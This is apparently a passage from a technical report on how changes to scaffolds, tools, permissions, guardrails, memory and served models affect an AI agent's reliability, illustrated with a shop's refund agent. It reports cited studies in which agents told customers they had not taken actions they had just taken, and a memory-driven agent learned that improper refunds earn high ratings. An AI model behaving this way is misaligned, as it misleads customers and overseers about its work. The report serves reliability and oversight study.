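where μ is the overall average, αₘ is the effect of model m, βₕ is the effect of scaffold h, γₘₕ is the extra effect of that particular pairing (the *interaction*), and ε is rerun noise. Suppose two models each run twice in two scaffolds, with these success rates:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 89%, 87% | 81%, 79% |
| Model B | 77%, 75% | 77%, 75% |

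The overall average is 80%. Model A averages 84% and model B 76%, so the model effect is plus or minus 4 points. Scaffold X averages 82% and the other scaffold 78%, so the scaffold effect is plus or minus 2 points. If the two effects added up, model A in scaffold X would average 80 + 4 + 2 = 86%. It averages 88%, so the interaction is 2 points. Each run is 1 point away from the average for its model and scaffold.

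Squaring these effects and adding them up over the eight runs gives 128 for the model (64% of the total of 200), 32 for the scaffold (16%), 32 for the interaction (16%) and 8 for noise (4%). Moving from scaffold X to Y would lower model A's score by 8 points but wouldn't change model B's. The interaction matters because the scaffold's share doesn't show this difference.

Wang and colleagues ran five open models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and rerun noise for 18%. For questions about long patient histories, the scaffold and interaction together accounted for 40%. For workflows with clinical data, where agents rarely succeeded, noise accounted for 40%.

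The same formula gives a very different split for the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Applied to their published averages, it attributes about 3% of the variation to the model, about 88% to the scaffold, and the remaining 9% to interaction and noise combined. Both results can be correct, because the shares depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose. The medical study used models with different abilities, while Zhang and colleagues used three that were nearly equal.

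The shop can't tell from either split how much its own update matters. It is keeping its model, so it needs to compare the old and new scaffolds with that model. It should also rerun the old version to see how much the results vary without any change.

### Bank rules in five scaffolds

A scaffold can also affect how often an agent breaks rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four open models on 156 cases in a simulated bank. Customers asked for things such as fee refunds or withdrawal from a credit agreement, and a 40-section manual stated what the agent could do. A case counted as correct if the agent broke no rules and did everything the manual required.

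Huyut, who works for a bank in Turkey, compared five scaffolds. In the "pipeline", fixed code looked everything up in advance and asked the model for one list of actions and a message. In the "tool loop", the model had the full manual in its prompt and made its own lookups. The other three were versions of the tool loop. One made the agent search the manual for the relevant parts, one added a long customer history, and one had a second copy of the same model review each action and message.

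| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Manual by search | Long history | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |

Qwen was the most compliant model in the scaffold with the reviewer and the least compliant in the one where it had to search the manual. If a bank had tested the models in only one of these scaffolds, its choice of model could have depended on which scaffold it used.

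The evidence for Qwen's 11.5-point spread is strong (p < 0.001), but the evidence about the ranking is weaker. Many of the models' confidence intervals overlap, and the test of whether scaffolds affected the models differently gave p = 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Each combination ran each case once, so the study doesn't measure rerun noise separately. Huyut also turned off the models' reasoning, and the results may not apply to stronger models.

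Even a small detail of the scaffold, such as the order in which the model writes its outputs, can cause a wrong action. The pipeline had the model write its list of actions before its message to the customer. In several cases, the model noticed a mistake about dates while writing the message, but the forbidden action was already on the list and the program carried it out. In 26% of all violations, and 41% of those in the pipeline, two judging models agreed that the agent had told the customer it hadn't done what it had just done. An employee who checked only the agent's messages would have recorded these as correct refusals.

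### Edited tools

The model reads tool descriptions, so editing one can affect its decisions, just as editing the prompt can. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) changed one input at a time in tasks that agents could otherwise attempt normally. For Hunyuan-3-High, a Tencent model, rewriting a tool description to be false reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. Some of the researchers work for Tencent, and this comparison covers only that model.

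Xu and colleagues explain that an agent can still call a tool whose description is false, without getting an error message. Suppose the shop's payment company changes its refund tool to take amounts in cents, but the description still lists dollars. The agent would refund 45 cents for the $45 kettle, and the refund would appear to have gone through normally.

Better tools can improve an agent without any change to its model. In *AT-AT*, Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent read logs of past tasks and edit the tools' descriptions and code. They tested the new tools in simulated customer service, where an agent running on GPT-4.1 attempted each task 30 times. Success on telecom tasks rose by 7.25 points, a statistically significant gain. One useful edit added the customer's remaining data to the output of a tool that already reported data use and the plan limit, so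 the agent no longer had to calculate it.

Other edits did harm or had no clear effect. Tool descriptions rewritten by an older method, DRAFT, significantly lowered success on the same telecom tasks. On retail tasks, every set of edited tools did worse than the originals, but not significantly. New descriptions reduced costs or tool errors on each of three Netflix production tool servers, but increased the number of completed tasks on only one. The researchers work at Netflix and were testing their own method.

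The number of tools is no better guide. Zhang and colleagues include a report from the software company Vercel that cutting an agent from 15 tools to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. But when Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools or its command line, Opus 5's result changed by at most one task. The shop should test a new tool on old requests that don't need it, as well as on new ones that do.

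### New permissions

A change can make each failure more harmful without changing the success rate. If p is the share of requests that fail and L is the average loss per failure, the expected loss per request is p × L. A log of successes and failures provides evidence only about p.

Suppose the shop has always sent refunds to the card that paid for the order, and it now lets the agent send them to any bank account the customer names. The agent still gets 10 refunds in 1,000 wrong, a 99% success rate, and the average wrong refund is still $45. When the money went to the original card, the shop knew who had it and recovered two-thirds, so ten errors cost $150. If the shop recovers nothing from the new accounts, ten errors cost $450, three times as much.

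The old record also contains no evidence about how the agent uses the new permission. None of the 1,000 customers could have tricked it into paying a stranger's account, because the tool didn't allow that. The new permission gives attackers more reason to try.

Like an edit to the payment rule, a permission that adds no text for the model to read leaves valid the evidence about the model's error rate. A higher limit on the shop's access key, for example, would invalidate only the evidence about the largest possible loss. A new option in the refund tool affects both kinds of evidence, because the model reads a new description and can also do more damage. Until the shop has tested the option, it can require an employee to approve every payment that uses it.

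### Guardrails

Huyut compared the same agents with and without a guardrail, a reviewer that checked every message and every action that would change something at the bank. If the reviewer blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could try something else.

| Result over the four models | Tool loop without reviewer | With reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a rule violation | 9.6% | 6.4% |
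| Cases with a required action missing | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Correct on fee refunds | 88% | 96% |
| Correct on unauthorized payments | 69% | 88% |
| Correct on credit withdrawals | 67% | 67% |

The drop in violations was statistically significant. The reviewer did not stop more permitted actions, though Huyut had predicted it would. The agents used about 1.8 times as many input tokens. This is one experiment in a simulated bank, and Huyut cites a less selective guardrail, by Ahn and Kim, which blocked violations but also refused too many permitted requests.

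A low error rate behind a guardrail reveals little about the agent itself. Let v be the share of requests on which the agent attempts a violation, and b the share of those attempts that the guardrail stops. If the agent gives up after a block, the violation rate in the log is

r = v(1 − b).

A logged violation rate of 1% could come from an agent that attempts violations on 1% of requests, with a guardrail that stops none of them. It could also come from an agent that attempts them on 10% of requests, with a guardrail that stops 90%. If the shop removed the guardrail, the first agent's rate would stay at 1%, while the second's would rise to 10%. The shop can't tell which agent it has from a log that contains only completed actions.

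Recording every blocked action helps, but the number of blocks isn't a direct measure of v. Huyut's reviewer blocked at least one action in 14.1% of cases, but without the reviewer the same agents broke rules in only 9.6% of cases. Some of the blocked actions may have been within the rules. To find out how the agent behaves without the guardrail, the shop would have to turn the guardrail off in a test environment where no real money moves.

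Adding or tightening a guardrail also calls for a retest. The agent may refuse more customers, or respond to a blocked action by trying another wrong one. If the guardrail sends blocked requests to another model, that model needs its own reliability record.

The reviewer failed on credit withdrawals, where customers had 14 days to withdraw and the agents often counted the days wrong. Huyut suggests that the reviewer made the same mistake because it was the same model. If the shop used this design, a new set of weights would change both the agent and its guardrail, so the shop would need new evidence about both. Huyut recommends ordinary code for rules that depend on arithmetic. A program that checks whether an order is within the shop's 30-day return period would keep working when the weights change, provided that it takes the date from the order system and not from the model.

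## Persistent memory and retrieval corpora

An agent with memory changes its own configuration as it works. After a shop's agent refunds a cracked kettle, it may save a note that the customer reported a damaged delivery. If the customer writes again, the model will read that note before deciding what to do. An employee may also add a holiday returns policy to the retrieval corpus. Both changes can affect the next refund even though the weights, prompt, scaffold and tools are the same.

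### Four kinds of changing text

| Text | Who writes it | How it reaches the model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session context | The customer, the model and the tools | The scaffold resends the conversation at every step | "My kettle arrived cracked" |
| Persistent memory | The agent or a separate memory service | The scaffold adds all saved notes, or only those that match the request | "Reported a damaged delivery in May" |
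| Learned skills | The agent, based on its past results | The scaffold adds them as advice or worked examples | "Check the photo before offering a refund" |
| Retrieved documents | Employees or outside publishers | A search pastes in the best-matching passages | The returns policy |

All four end up in one block of text. In An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, the model's response to a request with retrieved documents is G(i ⊕ Dₖ ⊕ q), where G is the model, i the instructions, Dₖ the k best-matching documents, q the request, and ⊕ the template that joins them. With notes and skills M added, the response becomes

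r = G(i ⊕ M ⊕ Dₖ ⊕ q).

Memory designs differ in how they choose M. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that popular chat assistants usually put a fixed set of notes about the user into the system prompt. Other systems search for relevant notes, and some agents read and edit text files.

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, describe how memory changes after each session t:

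Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, Hₜ; θ).

Here Hₜ is the session's conversation, U is the procedure that writes the memory M, and θ is that procedure's settings, including the model and prompts it uses. U and θ can stay fixed for months while M changes every day.

Session context is the least troublesome of the four because it disappears when the conversation ends. Very long sessions might still change an agent's behavior, but this effect is easy to mismeasure. In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) saw an agent's answers drift as its context grew, then traced the drift to the repetitive filler text used in the test. With varied filler, he found no measurable drift up to 150,000 tokens. He tested only one agent, which he had developed himself.

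### Drift with fixed weights

An agent with persistent memory can learn a bad habit from a single interaction. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that remembered its actions and the ratings it received. Every ten rounds, they tested it on ten requests. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when its rate of unsafe responses jumped. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings.

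This was one simulation with few test requests, so it can't show how often such a collapse would happen. The team also wrote 40 cases in which past feedback favored a harmful action, such as reassuring a patient who needed urgent care. With that feedback in memory, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted against the interests of the user or the business in over 60% of cases on average, compared with none without it.

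Ordinary work can also weaken seemingly unrelated safety behavior. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent spent three rounds repairing software and saved the strategies it had learned. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% once those strategies were in its context, even though its weights had not changed.

A rise in errors over time doesn't by itself show that memory is the cause. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested an email agent on an Enron employee's mailbox from the period before the company's collapse. Violations accumulated whether or not the agent had memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

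To separate the two effects, the researchers saved copies of an agent's memory every 200 interactions and ran the same 40 requests against each copy. They counted a violation only if the agent committed it with memory but not without it, and they could trace it to something the agent had retrieved. In a simulated medical practice and a simulated university office, the violation rate usually rose as memory grew. It reached about 30% to 50% in designs that searched the whole history, but often stayed at 10% to 20% in one that favored recent entries. These figures overstate the rate in normal use, because the researchers chose requests that had caused violations in a pilot. A random sample of harmless requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

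One agent's memory contained a summary of two emails about severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 to different employees. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure neither email supported. The refund agent could make a similar mistake if its memory merged two customers' settlements into a "usual" amount.

Even irrelevant memories can change an agent's behavior. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave coding agents a saved note describing a workflow that exposed passwords, then surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated developer notes. Adding more of these notes led agents to expose more passwords in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent ever flagged the problem.

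### Agreement with the user

Memory can also make a model more likely to repeat a user's mistake. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, wrote conversations in which a user held a mistaken view, then asked a model a related question. They measured how often the model switched to the user's view on questions it had answered correctly without any history.

On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it had notes from Mem0, a commercial memory service. On science and medical questions, the corresponding rates were 1.1% and 3.5%. The study attributes much of the difference to how memory services extract notes. Mem0 tends to save what the user said and omit the assistant's correction. When the user had accepted the correction during the conversation, the rate on moral questions fell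 from 42.1% to 6.9%.

The refund agent faces a similar risk. Suppose a customer insists that sale items are refundable, and the agent explains that they aren't. If the memory keeps only the customer's claim, the agent could handle the next request with a note that supports the wrong answer.

A memory system can pass a recall test and still make an agent less accurate by supplying misleading memories. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, examined four existing memory benchmarks and found that in 47% to 66% of cases, the system failed to find the needed evidence and answered wrongly. Wrong answers despite good evidence were much less common, so these benchmarks mostly measure whether a system can find evidence. In their own test, adding a misleading personal memory before factual questions cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2%.

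*PersistBench* reports a median failure rate of 97% for this kind of agreement across 18 models. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that caused failures, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary conversations.

People can also deliberately plant false information or instructions in an agent's memory or documents. But most of the failures above involved no attacker, so a filter for malicious text would probably have missed them.

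### When memory helps

The same influence can correct a model's mistakes. In Bensal and colleagues' conversations, when the user was right and the model was initially wrong, the earlier conversation or notes from it led the model to the correct answer 72% to 87% of the time on moral questions and 38% to 43% of the time on science and medical questions. For the shop, an accurate note about an earlier claim could prevent a duplicate refund.

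Useful memories may not stay useful after a model upgrade. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites two systems, Trace2Skill and SkillOpt, in which skills learned with one model still helped others. It also cites MemCollab, which found that copying one model's memory to another could make the second model perform worse than it would with no memory.

A new model can also damage the memory it takes over. Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems over 50 sessions. One, which regularly rewrites its notes to fit a word limit, lost 30% of its facts under Claude Haiku 4.5 and 88% under the newer Haiku 5.5. When the researchers replaced Haiku 4.5 as the writer after session 30, the memory lost 64 percentage points more of its facts than it did without the swap. Systems that stored the original text barely changed. Operators whose agents rewrite their notes should save a copy before changing models,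 because going back to the old model wouldn't restore what the new one deleted.

### Retrieved documents and safety

Retrieval can greatly improve an agent's answers. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 5.3% of a set of harmless questions correctly from its own knowledge and 90.1% when it had a document containing the answer. Its accuracy fell to 30.2% when it had less of the useful evidence and distracting documents were mixed in.

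Retrieved documents can also weaken a model's refusals. An and colleagues asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without the five best-matching passages from Wikipedia. The passages markedly changed the behavior of eight models, mostly by making their answers less safe. The share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2% for Llama-3-8B, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained very safe.

Harmful documents explained only part of the increase. About 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came after passages that the researchers had classified as safe. The model sometimes used harmless facts for harmful purposes, such as drawing on a description of police GPS trackers to give advice on avoiding pursuit. It also added its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents. Even one document could noticeably change a model's behavior.

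Indira Saravanan and Fraser's newer study suggests that the effect depends on which documents the model receives. In all five open models they tested, unsafe answers were most common when a document contained the harmful answer and least common with random, irrelevant documents. Documents on the same topic that lacked the answer clearly raised the rate for Qwen 2.5 but had little or no such effect on the others. Safety test results from one corpus therefore may not apply to another, even with the same model. Both studies used fairly old models and automated judges, so the size of the effect in current agents is uncertain.

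### New documents and rebuilt indexes

A search index splits documents into passages, ranks them against the request and gives the agent the highest-ranked few. If the agent receives five passages and the shop adds six holiday offers that resemble its returns policy, the offers could push the policy out of the results. Rebuilding the index with longer passages or different search software could also change the ranking, even though every document's hash stays the same.

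There is little direct evidence on rebuilding indexes, but Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of adding similar text. One of their systems kept every past conversation and searched them all for relevant passages. Between sessions 8 and 50, its accuracy on facts that had never changed fell by 37 percentage points with GPT-4o mini. The right passage was still in the store but often didn't reach the model. The model rarely declined to answer, and increasingly gave a similar fact about someone else. When facts had changed, the system gave an outdated version 57% of the time.

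These were conversation histories, but policy documents could compete in the same way. When the shop shortens its return period, it should remove the old policy from the index as well as adding the new one. Levy and Berger suggest regularly checking that representative searches return current, relevant material. This would catch a missing policy, though they haven't measured how many failures the checks detect.

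### Why one hash can't identify the agent

The agent's notes change with almost every task, so any hash that includes them changes too. If each of 500 customers has a separate memory, the shop also has 500 configurations at any one time. Its 1,000 refunds average two per customer, far too few to estimate the agent's error rate for any one customer.

The pooled record can also hide large differences. Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of refunds wrong for 475 customers and 10.5% wrong for the other 25, whose notes contain mistakes. If all customers make equally many requests, the overall error rate is

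0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1.0%.

The log shows the familiar 1%, but that isn't the rate for any customer.

The record also overrepresents refunds handled when the agent had few notes. The shop based its $200 permission on a log that covers each customer's first two requests. If the agent saves one note per refund, it had at most one note about the customer during those requests. By the time every customer has made ten requests, 80% of all refunds will have involved at least two notes, which never happened in the log.

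When an agent shares memory across customers, a mistaken general lesson, such as "refunds earn high ratings", can affect all 500 at once, while a mistaken personal note affects only one. Shared notes can also expose one customer's details to another.

### Four partial remedies

| Remedy | Cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Version the rules for writing memory | Low; the shop hashes a few prompts and settings | The same rules can produce harmful notes |
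| Save dated copies of memory, documents and index | Storage, and protection for customers' personal details | Each copy is out of date after the next saved note |
| Limit what memory can influence | Some useful personalization, plus false alarms if the shop uses a filter | Instructions and filters don't stop every bad note |
| Test with aged and empty memory | Several times as many test runs | Future memories may differ from the tested ones |

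The shop's manifest already lists the rules for writing notes, which should include the prompt that tells the agent what to save, the model that writes the notes and any length limit. The record then supports a claim about the kind of memory these rules usually produce. Editing the rules calls for a retest, because they can change the agent's behavior a great deal. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with summaries that included the assistant's replies, agreement with users' mistaken moral views fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and recall improved slightly. But the summaries had no way to reconcile old and new information, so the researchers expect them to get worse as histories grow.

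Dated copies of the memory and documents help after something goes wrong. The shop can replay a disputed refund with the notes and documents the agent had at the time, or restore an earlier memory. Copies from every tenth round would have located the collapse that Shao and colleagues reported to within ten rounds, but wouldn't have prevented it. Each copy should include the search index, because rebuilding it from the same documents might produce a different ranking.

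Telling the model to be careful with its memories is easy but only partly effective. When Shao and colleagues instructed agents to treat memories as references and decide independently, harmful choices in their 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. A similar warning lowered recall by one percentage point in Bensal and colleagues' test. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' filter, which checks the retrieved notes before the model answers, caught 97% to 98% of violations in two simulated offices. Judging from its published scores, however, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) proposes using evidence from later tasks to decide when an agent may reuse what it has learned.

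If the refund tool takes the price and purchase date from the order system, a false note can't alter either one. The note could still lead the model to approve a refund that the customer isn't owed.

To test aged memory, the shop can replay the same requests with an empty memory, a typical one and the fullest one it has. For 300 requests, that takes 900 runs, not counting repeats. The replays should use read-only copies of the memory, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did, so that one test doesn't affect the next. They should also use real refund tasks, because a quiz about the notes would make the agent look too reliable. Zhu and colleagues found that agents did worse when a task implicitly depended on a remembered fact than when someone asked for the fact directly.

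Limiting the size of memory makes these tests more useful. If the agent keeps only the last five notes per customer, a test with five notes covers the fullest memory it can have, though not every possible combination of notes. However, the agent might forget an old claim that matters. General lessons need stricter control because they affect every customer. The shop can have an employee approve each lesson before the agent uses it, then version and test it like an edit to the system prompt.

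## Detecting changes that nobody announced

Since the shop can't hash the vendor's weights or serving stack, it can detect an unannounced change to them only by sending requests to the endpoint and comparing the answers with earlier ones. An unchanged model's answers also vary, so the shop needs to compare many answers and test whether the new ones differ from the old ones by more than chance would explain.

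### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out a procedure for this:

1. Send a fixed set of prompts, several times each, to a trusted copy of the model. The answers are the reference sample, P.
2. Send the same prompts to the endpoint with the same settings. These answers are the second sample, Q.
3. Compute the distance between the two samples, called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD).
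4. Pool the answers, deal them at random into two new groups and recompute the distance. Repeat this about 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled distances are as large as the real one, conclude that the endpoint differs from the reference.

For an open model, the tester can run the published weights as the reference. For a closed model, the reference can be the same endpoint at an earlier date, so the tester would have to collect a sample before anything changed.

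The distance depends on a similarity score k(z, z′) for two answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which the two texts match. Then

MMD(P, Q) = average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q.

If both samples come from the same model, answers are about as similar between the samples as within them, and the MMD is close to zero. Suppose the reference model answers a one-word prompt with "refund" 80% of the time and "escalate" 20%, while the endpoint now gives each answer half the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two endpoint answers match with probability 0.5, and a reference answer matches an endpoint answer with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

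The number of answers determines whether the test can detect this change. If the tester collects ten answers from each side and gets exactly these proportions, shuffling produces a gap at least as large about 35% of the time, so the test doesn't detect the change. With 100 answers from each side in the same proportions, shuffling almost never produces a gap that large.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a quantized or watermarked model. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that nine companies offered for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if its outputs differed from those of Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision, and 11 met that criterion. The outputs of one endpoint were about as far from those of Meta's weights as the outputs of a different model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. Liang,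 a coauthor, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed, though the paper states that he did not share the work with any provider before publication. The audit results are now out of date because both the models and the serving software have changed.

### Log-probability tracking

Text shows only which token the model chose, but some endpoints also return *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities.

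The numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, for the batching reasons described earlier, so checking them for equality would raise constant false alarms. The researchers instead average each token's log probability over several requests before and after a given time. Their statistic is the average gap between those means,

S = (1/n) × sum over the n tokens of |mean before − mean after|,

and they use the same kind of shuffling to judge whether S is too large for chance.

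One study tested detection methods on 290 altered copies of five small open models. It scored each method on how well it separated altered from unaltered models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, 100 fixed algebra questions scored 0.878, and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Changes made with adapters were much harder for every method to detect. In one small model, a single adapter step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as a step of full fine-tuning.

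At GPT-4.1 prices, one request an hour costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for an hourly round of Model Equality Testing and $332 for the algebra questions. Each comparison used ten requests from each side, so collecting the new sample at this rate takes ten hours.

Of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities, including those for all the available xAI models, several OpenAI models and many open models. Access can also disappear. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not on its own service.

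The researchers monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had no independent record of what had changed. Two providers declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same but the text attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial edit to the tokenizer, which converts between tokens and text.

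### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

A cheaper text-only method uses near-ties between tokens, which also make quantized models change their choices. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one first token. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie on these prompts, so that one of the answers stops appearing.

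The method samples five such prompts 50 times each for a reference, then three times each at every check. If a prompt's two answers are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same answer all three times in a quarter of checks. It will do this for all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000 (0.25⁵). Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The method scored 0.9 on a similar set of altered models, while the best version of Model Equality Testing scored 0.88 at $67 a year.

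In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the researchers found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog explains one of them. On January 29, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter model. The method doesn't work on every endpoint. The researchers found usable prompts on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched, and two endpoints didn't show the reasoning text that contained the first token.

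### Resellers that may have substituted models

Some resellers appear to serve a different model from the start. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models in regions the official providers don't serve, without documenting where the answers come from. The study found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, and tested eight models on each of three popular services.

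Zhang and colleagues used a *fingerprinting* tool, which sends chosen questions to an endpoint and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.8%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Other mismatches were between close relatives, such as GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, where a tool error is more plausible. In tests on endpoints whose models were known, the tool missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model. The researchers treat a match to a different model as evidence of substitution, but not as proof of it or of the seller's intent.

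A substitute model can also do well on an easy check. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen, when run directly, scored within 1.7 points of the real GPT-4o-mini on graduate-level science questions but 11.1 points lower on competition math.

### Interpreting the results

A detected change may not affect how the agent handles refunds. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between their distance measure and differences in programming accuracy (R² = 0.39). Log-probability tracking can't distinguish new weights from a new graphics card. An alarm from it gives the shop a reason to retest the agent but no estimate of the new error rate.

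Hidden instructions can also cause a test to report a change. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept five models' weights fixed and added system prompts of different lengths. Model Equality Testing reported a difference in 10 of 15 cases, including three in which the prompt was a single space. Their own test, which compares how a model chooses among equivalent tools, such as three ways to create a calendar event, reported a difference in only one case. The two tests gave different results for six of nine commercial endpoints.

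Wang and colleagues count these alarms as false because they want to know whether the weights are the same. A text-based alarm is still useful to the shop, though, because an instruction that a host secretly adds to the prompt is a real configuration change. Such an instruction might change how the agent handles refunds without changing which calendar tool it chooses.

An endpoint can pass tests for model changes and still perform much worse than the official service. All three resellers' Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints matched the expected fingerprint, and Model Equality Testing found no difference on competition math. Yet their accuracy on medical questions was about 37%, compared with 83.8% on Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not determine why.

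Changes that affect only some requests are easy to miss. If a provider misroutes 0.8% of requests at random, as Anthropic did at first in August 2025, a check of 15 requests has an 89% chance of including no misrouted ones (0.992¹⁵). Wang and colleagues sent 1,000 requests to simulated endpoints that used a cheaper model for half their traffic, and their test still didn't flag these endpoints. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that are unusual for the advertised model. It reports detecting low rates of substitution with few requests, while allowing for undocumented settings used by honest providers.

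The long-running log-probability monitor compared each day's samples with the previous day's, so the shop would also need to compare samples with its original baseline to catch the gradual drift described earlier.

### Probe tasks and attestation

| Method | What the tester needs | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text from a trusted reference | Small changes; accuracy on other prompts |
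| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | Changes that don't affect the first token |
| Nearly tied prompts | A visible first token | The same |
| Tool-choice comparison | Tool calls from a trusted reference | Whether the tool calls are correct |
| Fixed probe tasks | Tasks with known answers | Small changes in accuracy; other tasks |
| Attestation | The provider's cooperation | How reliable the attested system is |

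Fixed probe tasks, such as the shop's old refund requests or Moonshot's tool-call tests for Kimi hosts, measure something closer to reliability. They cost more because each task needs a full answer and detecting rare errors takes many tasks. DailyBench, a project that ran benchmarks on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The shop could run a cheap detector hourly and replay refunds when it raises an alarm, and also replay them on a schedule to catch changes the detector misses.

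*Attestation* is direct evidence of what the provider ran. The model runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the hardware that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and how the customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value.

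*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out that this check alone covers what the provider installed, not what the machine later computed. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights at startup and signs a statement linking that hash, the system prompt and the input to each output. With such a statement, the shop could change the weights entry in its manifest from "declared" to "checked".

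*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a modest slowdown, below 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. The customer must still trust the chip maker, and trust the cloud company to protect the hardware from physical attack. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence becomes less reliable as the list of approved measurements goes out of date.

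The main obstacle is availability. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon sell the underlying technology but don't offer it through their model endpoints, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents such a service. The paper estimates that if vendors were required to provide it, they could comply within two to three years. Purely cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note that one such method takes several minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model.

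### The interview agent Zara

A company can also watch for changes by having people rate the agent's real work. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied Zara, a voice-and-video agent that interviews job applicants for the recruiting firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches, on nine aspects such as latency, audio quality and conversation structure.

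The researchers had to reconstruct the agent's change log from its code repository. They found three deployments that could have changed its behavior. The table compares the two batches after each deployment with the two before it, adjusted for who did the scoring. The index averages the nine scores. One standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread between interviews.

| Deployment | Main changes | Index (SD) | Critical failures (points) |
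|---|---|---|---|
| April 12 | New voice model, rewritten speech component, large prompt rewrite | +0.20 | +4.7 |
| July 16 | Next voice model, regional routing, shorter prompt | 0.00 | −0.8 |
| July 29 | Reconnection timeout, question tracker | +0.12 | −0.7 |

Each comparison has only four batches, so the researchers treat these figures as rough estimates of size, not proven effects. The April deployment may have improved ordinary interviews while making serious failures more common.

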